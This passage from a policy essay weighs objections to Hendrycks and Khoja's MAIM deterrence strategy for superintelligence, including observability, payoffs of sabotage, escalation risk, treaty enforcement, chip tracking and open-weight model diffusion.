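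Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection that red lines are missing by arguing that a recursion, in which AI does all of the AI research, is one, and that vague lines can also work. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying how devastating, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But a recursion would be harder to recognize than a nationwide power cut. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and a spy would struggle to tell a laboratory where AI does most of the research from one where it does all of it.

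Hidden projects are another difficulty. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that MAIM depends on each side seeing what the other is doing, which is harder than its authors admit. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's treaty draft, that a recursion might take only days or weeks. They answer that most projections give it months or years, and that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

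Their confidence rests on frontier development needing enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat. This is true of the largest training runs. But finished models can run without the fast connections between chips that training needs, so a state could spread thousands of AI systems doing research across many ordinary sites. These systems would still need large computers for some experiments, but an attacker would have to find far more targets, some of them shared with hospitals and banks.

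Even a visible threat of sabotage may not deter a state from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who say that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. In the two-state example with a 2 per cent risk, a state gets 3 from mutual restraint and 4.5 from racing alone. If a sabotaged project left it with 2, because it had wasted 1 on the attempt, it would still race unless it expected sabotage to succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that raced anyway, because that state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods.

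The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. In the earlier arithmetic, war with a nuclear power was worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe was above 75 per cent. Suppose instead that sabotage did the attacker 1 unit of harm, removed the danger, and had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that did 15 units of harm. The attacker would then gain from sabotage whenever the chance of catastrophe was above 12.5 per cent. This lower threshold makes the threat more believable than a threat of invasion, but it also means that a fairly worried government might accept a one-in-ten chance of war with a nuclear power.

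Sabotage may also only delay the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A year later, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reported that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up the programme in negotiations had not succeeded so far. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and its AI industry is far larger than Iran's nuclear industry.

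### From sabotage to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to cooperation. They say MAIM needs no treaty in its simplest form, but its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt to development unless each could detect and stop violations. Sabotage would give an AI treaty the penalty that Kyoto lacked, and it would work even against a state that ignored tariffs.

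States would have to negotiate the measures meant to keep the peace, including the ban on fortified data centres, the inspections and any shared off-switch. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify one. MAIM has a milder version of the same problem, since states can spy without permission but need permission to inspect. It therefore looks more like a way to enforce a treaty, or to gain time for one, than a replacement for one. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not want the standoff to last for decades.

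The American lead McGuire proposes would also prepare for an agreement, but the two strategies work against each other. McGuire wants China to see a wide and growing American lead and give up. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, and expect a state in that position to attack. If they are right, the final months of McGuire's plan would be its most dangerous. If McGuire is right that China would fear reprisal from superior American AI, the threat of Chinese sabotage would weaken as the lead grew.

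### The states and companies behind the leaders

A lead over China does not keep dangerous AI from everyone else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. McGuire, interviewed there, called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best with open weights. A 24-month lead would lengthen the adaptation buffer that Toner describes, but each new capability would still spread.

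Hendrycks and colleagues do address this, but by means other than sabotage. Terrorists may not respond to threats, so the proposal is to keep chips and dangerous models away from them. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track the chips as they track enriched uranium. The chips could also report their location and switch themselves off if smuggled. Developers would keep the weights of the most dangerous models secret. Much of this needs China's help, because American secrecy is of little use if a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model.

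The paper considers protection against a superpower's spies unrealistic, and its form of deterrence requires each superpower to be able to reach the other's projects. But the companies must also keep out terrorists and their own disaffected staff. Their security would have to be weak enough for Chinese intelligence to get in and strong enough to stop anyone less skilled, which becomes harder as AI makes less skilled attackers better at breaking in.

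Other governments gain little influence from either strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. A deal between the United States and China would not remove that danger unless Russia believed it. Canada and Barbados can neither lead in AI nor credibly threaten the countries that do, so they would have to rely on the leaders' caution or on a treaty that gave them some say.
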